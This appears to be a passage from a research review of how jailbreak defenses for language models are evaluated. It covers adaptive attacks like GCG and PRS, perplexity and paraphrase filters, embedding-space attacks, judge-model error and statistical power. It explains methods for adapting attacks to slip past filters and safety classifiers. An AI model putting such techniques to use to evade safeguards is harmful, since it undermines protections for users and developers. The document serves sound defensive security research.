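However, the theorem assumes that the harmful request is drawn at random from a pool of such requests, so it doesn't cover a user who adds their own examples of the assistant complying. The same paper presents that method as an attack and reports 81 percent success with it on GPT-4. In the paper's model, each compliant example shifts the weight back toward harmful behavior, so enough of them should outweigh any fixed number of refusals. An attack adapted to this defense would start by adding compliant examples, but the headline figure of zero was not measured against an adapted attack.

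Kumar and colleagues came closer to a proper adaptive test when they evaluated three faster versions of erase-and-check that have no guarantee. They rewrote GCG to attack their DistilBERT filter directly, a white-box attack with some adaptation. Against the filter alone, strings of 20 tokens succeeded every time. RandEC, one of the faster versions, also checks a random 30 percent of the shortened prompts and caught more than 90 percent of the attacks. The other two caught about 94 and 76 percent.

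The search had looked for strings that fooled the filter on the full prompt, without requiring that they still work after the defense erased some of their tokens. Erasing tokens is central to the method, so this is the third error from the image literature, an attack that does not target the way the defense works.

If an attacker found a 20-token string that fooled RandEC's filter even with some of its final tokens removed, only the version with the entire string removed would expose the request. RandEC would check that version 30 percent of the time. By a rough calculation, its detection rate against the best attack of this length could therefore be anywhere from about 30 percent to a little over 90. It may be impossible to find such a string, but the reported test did not include a search for one. Athalye and colleagues had dealt with the same problem in randomized image defenses by averaging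 over the random choices while searching for an attack.

The second error, using a weak or badly tuned attack, occurred in the evaluation of Circuit Breakers, a defense that changes the model through training. Its developers tested it with an embedding-space attack, which can be a very strong test. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Schwinn and Geisler later made three modifications to that attack and achieved a 100 percent success rate on both models the developers had released. As with several image defenses, the developers had chosen the right kind of attack but used too weak a version of it.

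### What shared benchmarks make easy

Many of these tests draw on a few public collections. AdvBench, released in the same 2023 paper as GCG, contains about 500 harmful instructions and a separate set of harmful strings that an attack should make the model reproduce exactly. HarmBench is a newer collection of harmful requests, including copyright violations and requests with additional context.

Both collections list what an attacker might want, but a tester still has to supply the jailbreaks. A test that uses them can still be adaptive, and Nasr and colleagues ran their own adaptive jailbreak attacks on requests from HarmBench. JailbreakBench also stores jailbreak prompts that researchers have already computed. A team can test a new defense on these prompts without running a new search, so the easiest test to run is one that repeats the first error.

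Testing on a shared list of requests can also give misleading results, even when the attacks are new. Kumar and colleagues used 400 of AdvBench's 520 harmful instructions to train and validate their DistilBERT filter and the other 120 to test it. The filter's perfect score on those 120 shows that it learned to recognize AdvBench instructions, but is much weaker evidence that it would recognize a harmful request from someone who writes differently. The guarantee of erase-and-check depends entirely on that ability.

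Schwinn and colleagues saw this danger in 2023 but still recommended simple, narrow benchmarks for the time being. Attacks on text were so inefficient that testers were likely to make mistakes, and a common procedure would reduce those mistakes. They suggested adding new benchmarks over time and measuring overfitting by the gap between a defense's results on old and new ones, as image researchers do with newer versions of ImageNet.

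Nasr and colleagues are more critical of fixed collections of attacks. Designers often use known attacks to build a defense and hope that it will generalize. In most of machine learning, a system that has overfitted to familiar cases is still useful for those cases. But an attacker can deliberately look for unfamiliar ones, so a good result on a small public collection may be very weak evidence of how a defense will handle the attacks it will face.

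### How common the errors are

Nobody seems to have counted how many papers on jailbreak defenses include an adaptive test, so the claim that these errors are widespread rests on examples. Nasr and colleagues write that "most" defenses no longer face strong adaptive attacks, but they give no figure. They chose their twelve defenses to cover a range of techniques, so the set is useful for checking whether any technique holds up but not for estimating how often papers skip adaptive tests.

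The works they cite for poor testing are also few and varied. They list eight that reuse known prompts and three that run optimization attacks without adapting them, and the paper by Xie and colleagues is on both lists. Judging by their titles, four of the ten works are about prompt injection, two are about guardrails for agents, two are developers' model cards, and only the 2023 papers by Xie and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues are specifically about jailbreaks.

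The image literature had better evidence on this point because Athalye and colleagues covered every defense of one type from a single conference. Someone could do the same for jailbreaks by recording the attacks used in each defense paper from one year of a major conference.

Some indirect evidence suggests that adaptive tests were rare for prompt injection. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) broke all eight defenses it examined and describes itself as the first work, as far as its authors know, on adaptive attacks against the safety of language-model agents. It also notes that adaptive attacks were already being studied for jailbreaks, so jailbreak research may have been ahead. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), a preliminary paper without peer review, observes that surveys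 of injection defenses catalog mechanisms and gaps but don't run a standard adaptive test of their own. It also names an exception, Progent, a defense that its developers tested against adaptive attacks.

Support for requiring adaptive evaluation in jailbreak-defense papers has probably grown since 2023. *Revisiting JBShield*, for example, calls it "a prerequisite for credible LLM-safety claims". Image researchers had largely accepted the same requirement by 2020, but they still overrated their defenses.

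## The case that discrete text calls for a different standard

Jain and colleagues knew this history when they tested some of the first defenses against GCG in September 2023. They accepted that nobody had built an image classifier that fully withstands white-box attacks, but they doubted that the testing standard from image research suited language models. An attacker can change a pixel slightly but can only swap one token for another, which makes the search for an attack much harder. They tried simple text versions of old image defenses and found that filtering and rewriting prompts worked better than that history had led them to expect.

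### Why computation should limit the attacker

Adversarial images are surprising because they look normal to people, so image researchers cap how much an attack can change a picture. Jain and colleagues argue that a similar cap has little meaning for a chatbot, since nobody checks the prompt before the model reads it. A user can rewrite the whole message. The only built-in limit is the context length, the maximum amount of text the model can process, and an attack needs far less than that.

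This argument is stronger for jailbreaks than for prompt injections. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out that a user who attacks a chatbot doesn't need stealth, but a third party who plants instructions in someone else's data might.

Jain and colleagues proposed limiting the attacker's computation instead, measured by the number of times the attacker runs the model. Attacks on text need many runs. With an image, the attacker can use one gradient calculation to work out how to change every pixel at once. A prompt consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, 32,000 of them for Llama 2, with no intermediate values between tokens, so GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist promising replacements. At each step it then runs the model on 512 candidate strings and keeps the best one. Including the gradient calculation, each step takes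 513 evaluations, so 500 steps on each of two models add up to the 513,000 evaluations in Jain and colleagues' budget.

Their estimate of five to six orders of magnitude compares GCG with very light image attacks, which can succeed after a single gradient calculation. GCG still needs roughly 500 to 5,000 times as many evaluations as white-box image attacks that run for 100 or 1,000 steps.

If a search takes this much computation, a defense can be useful just by making it take more. Jain and colleagues mention an image defense that cleans up pictures with a generative model. They say nobody had broken it, although two analyses suggested that it was insecure and merely took too much computation to attack.

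The computing time that attacks require also limits defenders. Adversarial training, the image defense that held up best, needs a steady supply of new attacks during training. An attack on an image takes a few gradient steps, but a single GCG string can take hours on several GPUs. As a substitute, Jain and colleagues trained a Llama model on ordinary instructions mixed with human-written harmful requests paired with refusals. GCG's success rate was 96 percent when the training data left out the harmful requests and 95 or 96 percent when it included them.

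### The perplexity filter

The perplexity filter averages the negative log probability that a language model assigns to each token in a prompt, and blocks the prompt if the average is too high. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, so a perplexity of 50 means that the model's predictions were about as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens.

Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, so all of those requests passed. A short stretch of gibberish can barely raise the average perplexity of a long, fluent request, so they also tested a windowed filter, which splits the prompt into chunks of ten tokens and blocks the prompt if any chunk exceeds the threshold. On five small models, the basic filter let through at most 1 percent of the prompts with GCG strings, and the windowed filter let through none.

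GCG had produced those strings without regard to the filter, so Jain and colleagues then adapted the attack. GCG normally minimizes a loss, *L*<sub>target</sub>, which is small when the model is likely to begin its answer the way the attacker wants. They added a second term for perplexity:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{target}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{ppl}}.$$

A larger *α* puts more weight on fluency. With *α* = 0.1, nearly all the attacks passed the basic filter, but only about 20 percent passed the windowed one. Even at this setting, the strings produced harmful answers hardly more often than a plain request with no attack, and larger values made them less effective. Jain and colleagues call this a stark departure from image research, where they would expect an attack to achieve both goals quickly.

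The windowed filter flagged about one in ten harmless instructions on average, but the share varied from 2.5 to 16 percent depending on which model calculated the perplexity. Jain and colleagues consider this too high for a filter that simply blocks prompts. They suggest sending suspicious prompts to other defenses, or using the filter to help identify malicious users.

Shorter attack strings did better. With *α* = 0.1, 52 percent of ten-token strings succeeded and 32 percent passed the windowed filter, compared with 32 and 17 percent of 20-token strings. Because these are separate rates, the share of ten-token strings that both passed the filter and produced a harmful answer could be anything up to 32 percent.

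One sanity check from image research is that an attacker with more options should not do worse. Someone with 20 tokens could take a good ten-token string and fill the remaining space with ordinary words, so the longer strings should have done about as well as the shorter ones. Jain and colleagues attribute the longer strings' worse results to searching a larger space with the same amount of computation. This is plausible, but it implies that the search missed the best 20-token strings and may have missed the best ten-token strings too.

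### Paraphrasing

In the second experiment, ChatGPT paraphrased each prompt before the target model received it. The attack success rates were as follows:

| Model | GCG, no defense | GCG, paraphrased | Plain request, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing removed almost all of the increase in harmful answers that the attack had caused. Alpaca answered nearly every harmful request even without an attack, so paraphrasing had few refusals to restore. The small drop in Alpaca's harmful answers came from cases in which ChatGPT refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt and Alpaca received that refusal instead. Paraphrasing also reduced the quality of answers to harmless instructions by roughly 10 to 15 percent.

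These GCG strings were not adapted to the paraphraser either. Jain and colleagues describe how an attacker with white-box access could adapt them by first finding a string that jailbreaks the target model, then searching for an input that makes the paraphraser reproduce it. They tried this with Llama 2 as the paraphraser, and it returned all ten tokens of the intended string. One example doesn't establish a success rate, but it shows that a white-box attacker could in principle get past paraphrasing, even with the tools of 2023. They expected the attack to be harder if the paraphraser was secret.

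An attacker may not need this procedure. Paraphrasing removes GCG's meaningless strings, but a jailbreak that relies on a persuasive story would probably still work after being paraphrased.

### Weak search tools

The perplexity results, like gradient masking, leave it unclear whether the defense resisted the attack or the search failed. On text, though, the gradient guides the search poorly even when the model has no defense.

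GCG scores a possible replacement by estimating its effect on the loss. If *e* is the vector that represents the current token and *e*′ is the vector for the replacement, the estimate is

$$L(e')-L(e)\approx(e'-e)\cdot\nabla_e L.$$

The gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but replacing a token is a large jump, so the estimate can be badly wrong. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that a replacement can also score well because it is far away rather than because it lies in the right direction, so GCG sometimes prefers distant tokens that are well off the best direction. When candidates were ranked by direction first, the attack succeeded more often and in fewer steps. But *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) still describes the discreteness of tokens as the core impediment to these attacks.

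Shortly before GCG appeared, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues found a way to test the attacks themselves. Two text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, had made Vicuna produce toxic words in at most 8 percent of cases. This could have meant that Vicuna's training had made it robust, or that the attacks were weak. To find out, the researchers built test cases that they knew had solutions. They took snippets of text from Wikipedia, placed up to a million token sequences in front of each, and recorded which token GPT-2, a small older model, produced next. For example, GPT-2 almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama", but a few preceding sequences make it produce a closing bracket instead. The attacks had to find a sequence that produced such a rare token.

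ARCA, the better of the two attacks, solved 11 percent of the puzzles, or 31 percent when it could use ten times as many tokens as the known solution. When an attack misses most of the solutions known to exist, its failure isn't much evidence that a model is robust. Carlini and colleagues used GPT-2 because brute force takes a lot of compute on larger models, but they expected the attacks to do even worse on models that are harder to attack.

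Carlini and colleagues also attacked four models that accept images as well as text. They searched over the pixels with PGD, the standard image attack, and made all four models produce the chosen toxic words every time. They conjectured that a better text search could also make text-only models produce harmful output. GCG soon supported this conjecture. It succeeded 79 percent of the time on Vicuna in Jain and colleagues' test, though the goal there was different.

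A similar check would have helped with the perplexity filter. A tester could have written a few fluent jailbreaks by hand, confirmed that they got past the filter and jailbroke the model, and then checked whether the search found any that worked as well.

### A second test of the perplexity filter

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) attacked the windowed filter again in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. Jonas Geiping co-wrote both this paper and the one by Jain and colleagues. The strongest attack they used, PRS, adds a string to a prewritten template, replaces tokens in the string at random, and keeps changes that make the desired answer more likely. It needs the model's output probabilities but no gradients.

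Boreiko and colleagues' adapted version of PRS keeps a change only if the prompt still passes the filter. This condition is probably easier to satisfy than Jain and colleagues' combined loss, which keeps pushing perplexity down after the string is fluent enough to pass. On Llama 2, the attack succeeded on 90 percent of 50 harmful requests without the filter. With the filter, it succeeded on 62 percent and used about seven times as much computation. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that the low success rates in the earlier paper created a "false sense of security".

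However, Jain and colleagues tested a stricter filter. Their windowed filter flagged about 9 percent of harmless instructions, whereas Boreiko and colleagues set the threshold to let 99.9 percent of ordinary text pass. Boreiko and colleagues also tried stricter settings on their own filter, which measures how common each pair of neighboring tokens is in a collection of a trillion tokens. When the threshold let 95 percent of ordinary text pass, it was hard to raise PRS's success rate on Llama 2 above 25 percent. A strict filter may therefore work fairly well against this attack, but it also blocks more of honest users' prompts.

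That burden can also vary by language. Even at the lenient setting, the token-pair filter rejected 29 percent of a set of requests translated into German and 69 percent of the same set in Finnish, compared with 0.3 percent of the English originals.

The same study shows how misleading it can be to test a defense with an unadapted attack. With no filter, PRS succeeded 89 percent of the time on average across ten models. The token-pair filter reduced this to zero when Boreiko and colleagues left the attack unchanged, but when they adapted it to the filter, it succeeded 82 percent of the time.

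### Searching without gradients

The results with PRS suggest that Jain and colleagues' finding on perplexity depended partly on GCG. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues similarly called gradient attacks on text "still unreliable" and generally recommended methods that work on the text directly.

In one of these methods, a language model proposes prompts, and reinforcement learning trains it to propose more like those that scored well. In another, a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising prompts found so far. People can also find jailbreaks by hand, through trial and error. All three approaches succeeded against defenses that had looked strong in their original tests. Gradient search sometimes works too. Against RPO, the defense that adds a fixed string to each prompt, it succeeded 96 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for reinforcement learning.

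The two defenses that looked most promising to Jain and colleagues both rely on GCG's strings being gibberish. Text written by a person or a language model is usually fluent, so a perplexity filter has little to detect.

But fluent attacks aren't always the most successful. Boreiko and colleagues also adapted three attacks designed to produce more natural text, which succeeded 10 to 19 percent of the time on average, compared with 82 percent for PRS. One of them, PAIR, asks a language model to rewrite the request. It had at most 60 attempts per request, while PRS could take 100,000 steps, so the comparison partly reflects how long each search ran. Nasr and colleagues assumed the attacker could use a large amount of computation. The best kind of search probably depends on the model, the defense and the available computation, so a tester who tries only one kind may easily overrate a defense.

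### What embedding-space attacks can show

A tester who has the model's weights can avoid the problem of discrete text with an embedding-space attack, which changes the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) sets no limit on the size of the change.

The attack by Schwinn and colleagues closely resembles PGD. If *e* stands for the embeddings of the prompt and *d* for the change to them, each step is

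$$d_{k+1}=d_k-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_d L(e+d)\big),$$

where *α* is now the step size and *L* is small when the model is likely to begin the desired harmful answer. The sign is negative because the attacker wants to reduce this loss, and there is no clipping because the change has no size limit. The attack adjusts all the chosen tokens at once, while GCG changes one at a time, which helps explain why it is so much faster. Producing the opening of an answer is not quite the same as producing a useful answer, however, and the model sometimes repeated the same phrase over and over.

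Every text prompt corresponds to some set of embeddings, but most sets of embeddings correspond to no text. If *V* is the vocabulary, *n* the number of tokens, *D* the length of each vector and *E* the conversion from tokens to vectors, then

$$\inf_{z\in\mathbb{R}^{n\times D}}L(z)\;\le\;\min_{t\in V^n}L(E(t)).$$

The best attack on the embeddings must therefore do at least as well as the best text attack of the same length, so if it failed to make the desired answer likely, no text attack of that length could succeed.

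A successful embedding attack proves much less. The vectors that the search finds don't correspond to words, so nobody can type them into a chatbot. Each model also has its own embeddings, so an attacker can't compute the vectors on an open model and use them directly against a closed product.

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) recommends embedding-space attacks as a sanity check. In other fields, a continuous attack with no size limit should succeed every time. Schwinn and Geisler caution that this may not carry over directly to language models, but a very low success rate is still a reason to suspect the attack is flawed, as it was for Circuit Breakers.

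The check is of little use for comparing defenses. Schwinn and Geisler also reached 100 percent against three models without the defense, so a perfect score does not distinguish a defended model from an undefended one. They describe the attack as unrealistically strong for testing closed models and relevant mostly to open ones, whose users can run it themselves.

Developers might still use embedding-space attacks to save time. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025) examines them as one possible quick way to predict how models will fare against realistic attacks. A reliable predictor would help developers compare versions of a model during training, even if no one could ever use the attack itself against the finished product.

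The argument from discrete text does not cover every input to a modern chatbot, because some models also accept images. These models convert a picture into vectors and process them alongside the text embeddings, so a user who uploads a picture has some continuous control over the input. Carlini and colleagues used this control to attack models in 2023. They had the models' weights, so their result applies most directly to open models.

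### How much protection the cost gives

Jain and colleagues think a defense that makes attacks require much more computation has value even if it can be broken. Nasr and colleagues ask only whether a defense works at all, deliberately leaving aside how hard it is to break. They accept that security can rest on computational difficulty, as in cryptography, but not when a cluster of GPUs could break the defense in 24 hours. Boreiko and colleagues similarly regard the extra computation needed to get past the windowed perplexity filter as a form of obscurity that makes the system look more robust than it is.

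The attacks in their test needed fairly little computation. With the windowed filter in place, the median attack on Llama 2 took about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, which a chip sustaining 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about 13 minutes. Real searches may use the hardware less efficiently, but computation on this scale would deter casual users more than determined ones. The larger obstacle to attacking a closed product may be getting the output probabilities that the search needs.

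A limit on computation also doesn't count work that someone has already done. Some GCG strings work on many requests and transfer to other models, so an attacker can reuse the result of one search many times. Boreiko and colleagues, who also measure attacks by computation, acknowledge that copying a jailbreak from a list would count as zero computation. They argue that such jailbreaks are of limited value because developers are likely to patch them. That argument applies less well to newly handwritten jailbreaks, which also require almost no computation.

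Jain and colleagues left open whether their results would last. They wrote that the weakness of search methods for adversarial text "may rapidly change in the future. Or it may not." They also wrote that much better search tools would make language-model security more like security in computer vision.

The tools have since improved. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI agents more than 30 published attack algorithms and had them repeatedly write and test new ones. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The best published algorithm fooled it on 47.5 percent of 40 held-out harmful requests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The best new algorithm fooled it on 80 percent with the same amount of computation. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the best new algorithm succeeded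 every time, while the best earlier one succeeded 82 percent of the time.

Most of this progress came from recombining and tuning existing methods, so the older algorithms probably had much room for improvement. The attacks in *Claudini* all required the model's weights, and fooling a safety classifier is only one part of jailbreaking a product that uses it. Searching over text is still much harder than searching over pixels, which gives some defenses real protection. But how much protection they get depends on the search tools available, so a defense that GCG could not break in 2023 needs to be retested against newer attacks.

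## The case that robustness to jailbreaks is harder to measure

Researchers who hold the third position agree that defenses need strong adaptive tests. But they think image-classifier researchers corrected their mistakes only because their problems were unusually easy to measure. A classifier's answer was either right or wrong, testers held attackers to the same limits, a strong attack took little computation, and anyone could download the model and repeat the test. Rando and colleagues argue that jailbreak research lacks all these conditions, and they warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress.

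Two other position papers make similar arguments. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) compares the conditions of image and language-model research. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) measures how much noise enters a typical test. Their agreement is not independent evidence, because the papers share four authors, including Leo Schwinn, who also led the 2023 paper that warned of a repeat of the image cycle.

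Schwinn and colleagues also expected independent re-tests to become rarer, because attacking a language model takes so much computation and human effort that few people have the resources or incentive to do it. Independent researchers had broken more than 50 published image defenses with adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve jailbreak defenses later the same year, so such corrections still happen, but twelve is a small share of published jailbreak defenses.

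### Harm has no formal definition

Someone who tests an image classifier only has to check whether the category changed. Nobody has a comparable rule for deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Schwinn and colleagues point out that counting changed words doesn't work, because the count doesn't measure meaning. For example, a refusal and a dangerous answer may share most of their words.

People also disagree about what is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that non-experts struggle to tell whether instructions for building a bomb would work. AdvBench includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries, according to Beyer and colleagues. HarmBench counts copyright violations as harmful, but some developers never trained their models to avoid reproducing existing text. These models get worse robustness scores because of that design choice, even if attacks have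 no effect on them.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark of 160 requests that its developers had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. Models complied with 31 to 52 percent of the requests without any jailbreak, partly because many were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A high attack success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

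A precise definition of a harmful answer does not guarantee that a test measures safety. Chouldechova and colleagues note that a tester could define a harmful answer as any answer that contains the word "hibiscus" and count such answers perfectly without learning anything about safety.

### Failed attacks are hard to interpret

Since a jailbreaker may write anything, testers have no equivalent of the limit *ε* on changes to an image. This makes defenses harder to compare. Testers also lose the sanity check that an attack with no limit should always succeed, because Schwinn and colleagues observe that jailbreaks, which are already unlimited, often fail unless people put in considerable manual work. On open models, embedding-space attacks can partly replace the missing check.

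Automated searches over text are slow, and most also have a questionable goal. They look for a prompt that makes the model likely to begin its answer with a fixed phrase, typically "Sure, here is". Beyer and colleagues measured how likely different models were to begin this way when given a harmless request for a blog post. The phrase was much less likely for some models than for others, and extremely unlikely for several with special safety training, including Circuit Breakers, probably because their training data contained similar phrases.

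An attack that aims for this phrase may therefore fail on a model that would comply using different words. R2D2, a model trained against GCG, does relatively well against other attacks that aim for the same kind of phrase, but it remains vulnerable to PAIR, which rewords requests and depends much less on a fixed opening. This resembles the third error from the image literature, using an attack that doesn't target how the defense works.

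The best attacks often come from human experts, according to Rando and colleagues. That makes a standard test hard to set up, because researchers can rerun an algorithm on every new defense but can't easily do the same with a group of people.

### Closed models change

Developers offer many of the most widely used models only through their own services, and often update them without saying so. A researcher who repeats a test a few months later may be testing a different system. The attack strings published with GCG in 2023 worked on some large commercial models, and several of those models later resisted them. Schwinn and colleagues say outsiders can't tell whether the developers made the models more robust or only blocked those strings. They suggest companies guarantee researchers access to unchanging versions for a set period.

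The same problem affects tests of open models if the judge is a commercial model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judge models, left out commercial judges partly for the practical reason that sending them harmful text frequently led to account suspensions.

### Errors by judge models

A judge can miss harmful answers and can flag harmless ones. If *α* is the true attack success rate, *t* is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and *f* is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake, the expected result of a test is

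$$\text{reported ASR}=t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look safer. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge labels 80 percent of each system's answers correctly. But the judge has *t* = 0.76 and *f* = 0.16 on the first system and *t* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.30 on the second, so the reported success rates are 46 percent and 60 percent.

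False positives matter most when the defense is strong. If no attack succeeds, the reported rate equals *f*, so a perfect version of the first system in this example would have a reported rate of 16 percent.

Rando and colleagues warn that a judge can also make a weak defense look perfect when the defense includes an output filter similar to the judge. Suppose attacks get harmful answers in 40 of 100 cases and the judge flags 30 of them. If the developer uses the same model as an output filter, the filter blocks those 30. The judge then flags none of the remaining answers, so the paper reports an attack success rate of zero, although ten attacks worked. An attacker who learned what the filter misses could raise the true rate much further, and the reported rate would stay at zero.

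Judges' error rate on real attacks is less clear. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four judges' verdicts with human labels on answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. When half of the answers were harmful, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after a correction for false positives.

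The near-chance result probably exaggerates how bad judges are in general. People labeled only answers that another judge, from the StrongREJECT benchmark, had flagged as harmful. This left out the obvious refusals, which judges presumably handle well. The paper's figures also need some caution, because it gives two different totals for the labeled answers and its percentages of harmful and harmless answers do not match its counts. Still, errors on the flagged answers matter because those answers determine a reported success rate.

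A larger comparison supports the worry that judges' errors differ between systems. Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks on 25 models and had the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges score the same 5.3 million answers. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25 percentage points on individual attacks and up to 24 on individual models. At least one judge must have been wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which.

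Judges' errors can also make a defense look weaker than it is. Beyer and colleagues cite an earlier finding that judges wrongly flag more answers from Circuit Breakers models than from ordinary ones.

Superficial features of an answer can influence judges too. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 language models to compare the safety of paired answers that were identical except that one began with an apology. The right verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always called the apologetic answer safer. The effect was smaller, at most 15 percentage points, when the judges compared answers from two different models. The result suggests that a defense might improve its score by teaching the model to apologize before it complies, although choosing the safer of two answers is a different task from deciding whether a jailbreak worked.

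Using several judges helps only partly. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that even their best panels remained sensitive to such features, and the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* sometimes agreed nearly unanimously on a wrong verdict. Attackers can also manipulate judges. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that a judge's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on the model used and the wording of its prompt.

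False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported an 89 percent success rate for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31 percent for GCG. GCG had one answer per request, while the other attack could pick the most promising of 392. Extra tries give an attack more chances to succeed, but they also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers as harmful, a perfect defense could appear to fail on 98 percent of requests after 392 independent tries.

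Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defense. This takes little time compared with running the attacks, and it would catch the worst of these problems, including a filter that misses the same harmful answers as the judge.

### What small tests can detect

Even with a perfect judge, most tests use too few requests to measure a success rate precisely. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the estimated rate is 50 percent and its standard error is

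$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{150}}\approx 0.041,$$

or about 4 percentage points. Beyer and colleagues calculate a 95 percent confidence interval of 41.7 to 58.3 percent. This covers only the luck of which requests ended up in the test.

Comparing two defenses is harder, because both estimates are uncertain. With *n* requests for each defense, the usual test computes

$$z=\frac{\hat p_1-\hat p_2}{\sqrt{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)/n}},$$

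where the numerator is the gap between the two measured rates and *p̄* is their average. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For success rates near 50 percent, this formula gives the following gaps in percentage points:

| Requests per defense | Measured gap needed for significance | True gap that a test would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
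| 50 | 20 | 28 |
| 100 (JailbreakBench) | 14 | 20 |
| 150 | 11 | 16 |
| 313 (StrongREJECT) | 8 | 11 |
| 520 (AdvBench) | 6 | 9 |

Many papers use only part of a benchmark, and Beyer and colleagues found tests with as few as 40 requests. Smaller gaps are detectable when attack success rates are close to zero. Even then, two defenses with measured rates of 2 and 6 percent on 150 requests do not differ significantly, although a paper might present the first as three times better.

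The formula treats the two sets of requests as unrelated, but researchers usually test both defenses on the same requests. In that case, comparing the results request by request can often detect smaller gaps. Readers can't do this when a paper publishes only the overall rates.

Beyer and colleagues applied a significance test to OpenAI's claim that its reasoning model o1 was better than rival models both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. They estimated the counts from a published graph. On StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests, o1 gave 274 safe answers and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 247. If the models were equally safe, a gap this large would arise by chance about 0.4 percent of the time. On 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, o1 responded correctly to 232 and Claude to 222, a gap that would arise by chance about 12 percent of the time.

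The first result also depended on the automated judge. When people checked the answers, they rated 92 percent of o1's and 90 percent of Claude's as safe, a gap that chance would produce about 38 percent of the time. The judge had underestimated the safe share for both models, and by more for Claude. Beyer and colleagues still consider OpenAI's overall conclusion sound because larger internal datasets supported it, but outside researchers usually have only the public datasets.

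Sampling noise matters much less for failures as large as those Nasr and colleagues found. Small tests can therefore show that a defense fails badly, but they are unreliable for ranking defenses that are about equally robust.

### Implementation details

Two teams can run the same attack on the same model and get different results because of small choices in the code. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 HarmBench requests and varied details that papers often leave out:

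| Setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's recommended prompt format, strict token filter | 77% |
| Default prompt format from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Token filter from a common GCG program | 78% |
| Unusual characters allowed | 73% |
| Model weights stored at lower precision | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

The token filter removes attack strings that a user could not type. A careful researcher might make any of these choices. The five setups with a system prompt gave rates between 71 and 85 percent. Chance may explain part of this range, because each rate comes from only 100 requests and these are the highest and lowest of five results. The drop to 47 percent without a system prompt is too large for chance to explain.

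A second experiment found a larger effect from an easily missed detail. Llama 2 starts every answer with an invisible space token, which the standard software doesn't add to GCG's target phrase. After 250 steps, GCG had succeeded on 91 percent of requests when the researchers added the token and 63 percent when they left it out. A team that overlooked the token while testing a defense could credit the defense with 28 percentage points of robustness that came from a mistake in the attack. Image researchers made the same kind of error with badly tuned attacks, but they had better sanity checks to catch it.

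### Progress on average and in the worst case

All three position papers include objections to their own arguments. One is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones, so the field must be making progress despite its poor measurements. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true in general, but they distinguish average-case from worst-case robustness. If *s(a)* is the chance that attack *a* succeeds and *A* is the mix of attacks that people commonly use, the two quantities are

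$$\text{average case}=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim A}[s(a)],\qquad \text{worst case}=\max_{a}\,s(a).$$

A developer can lower the average success rate of jailbreaks by training a model to refuse common ones, but the worst case doesn't improve if one unusual attack still works every time. Rando and colleagues think the field has barely improved the worst case, since most models still produce harmful content under some attack. They worry more about rare successes as models become more capable. For insults or crude jokes, a lower average helps, but one reliable jailbreak for weapons instructions could do great damage, especially if someone shares it.

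Measuring only the worst case can miss progress, though. If finding a working jailbreak used to take an hour and now takes a month, the worst case may not have changed, but far fewer people will succeed. Beyer and colleagues say that most research, including theirs, looks for jailbreaks that can be found in a reasonable time. This measure can capture such progress, but like any test that relies on a search, it depends on how good the available attacks are.

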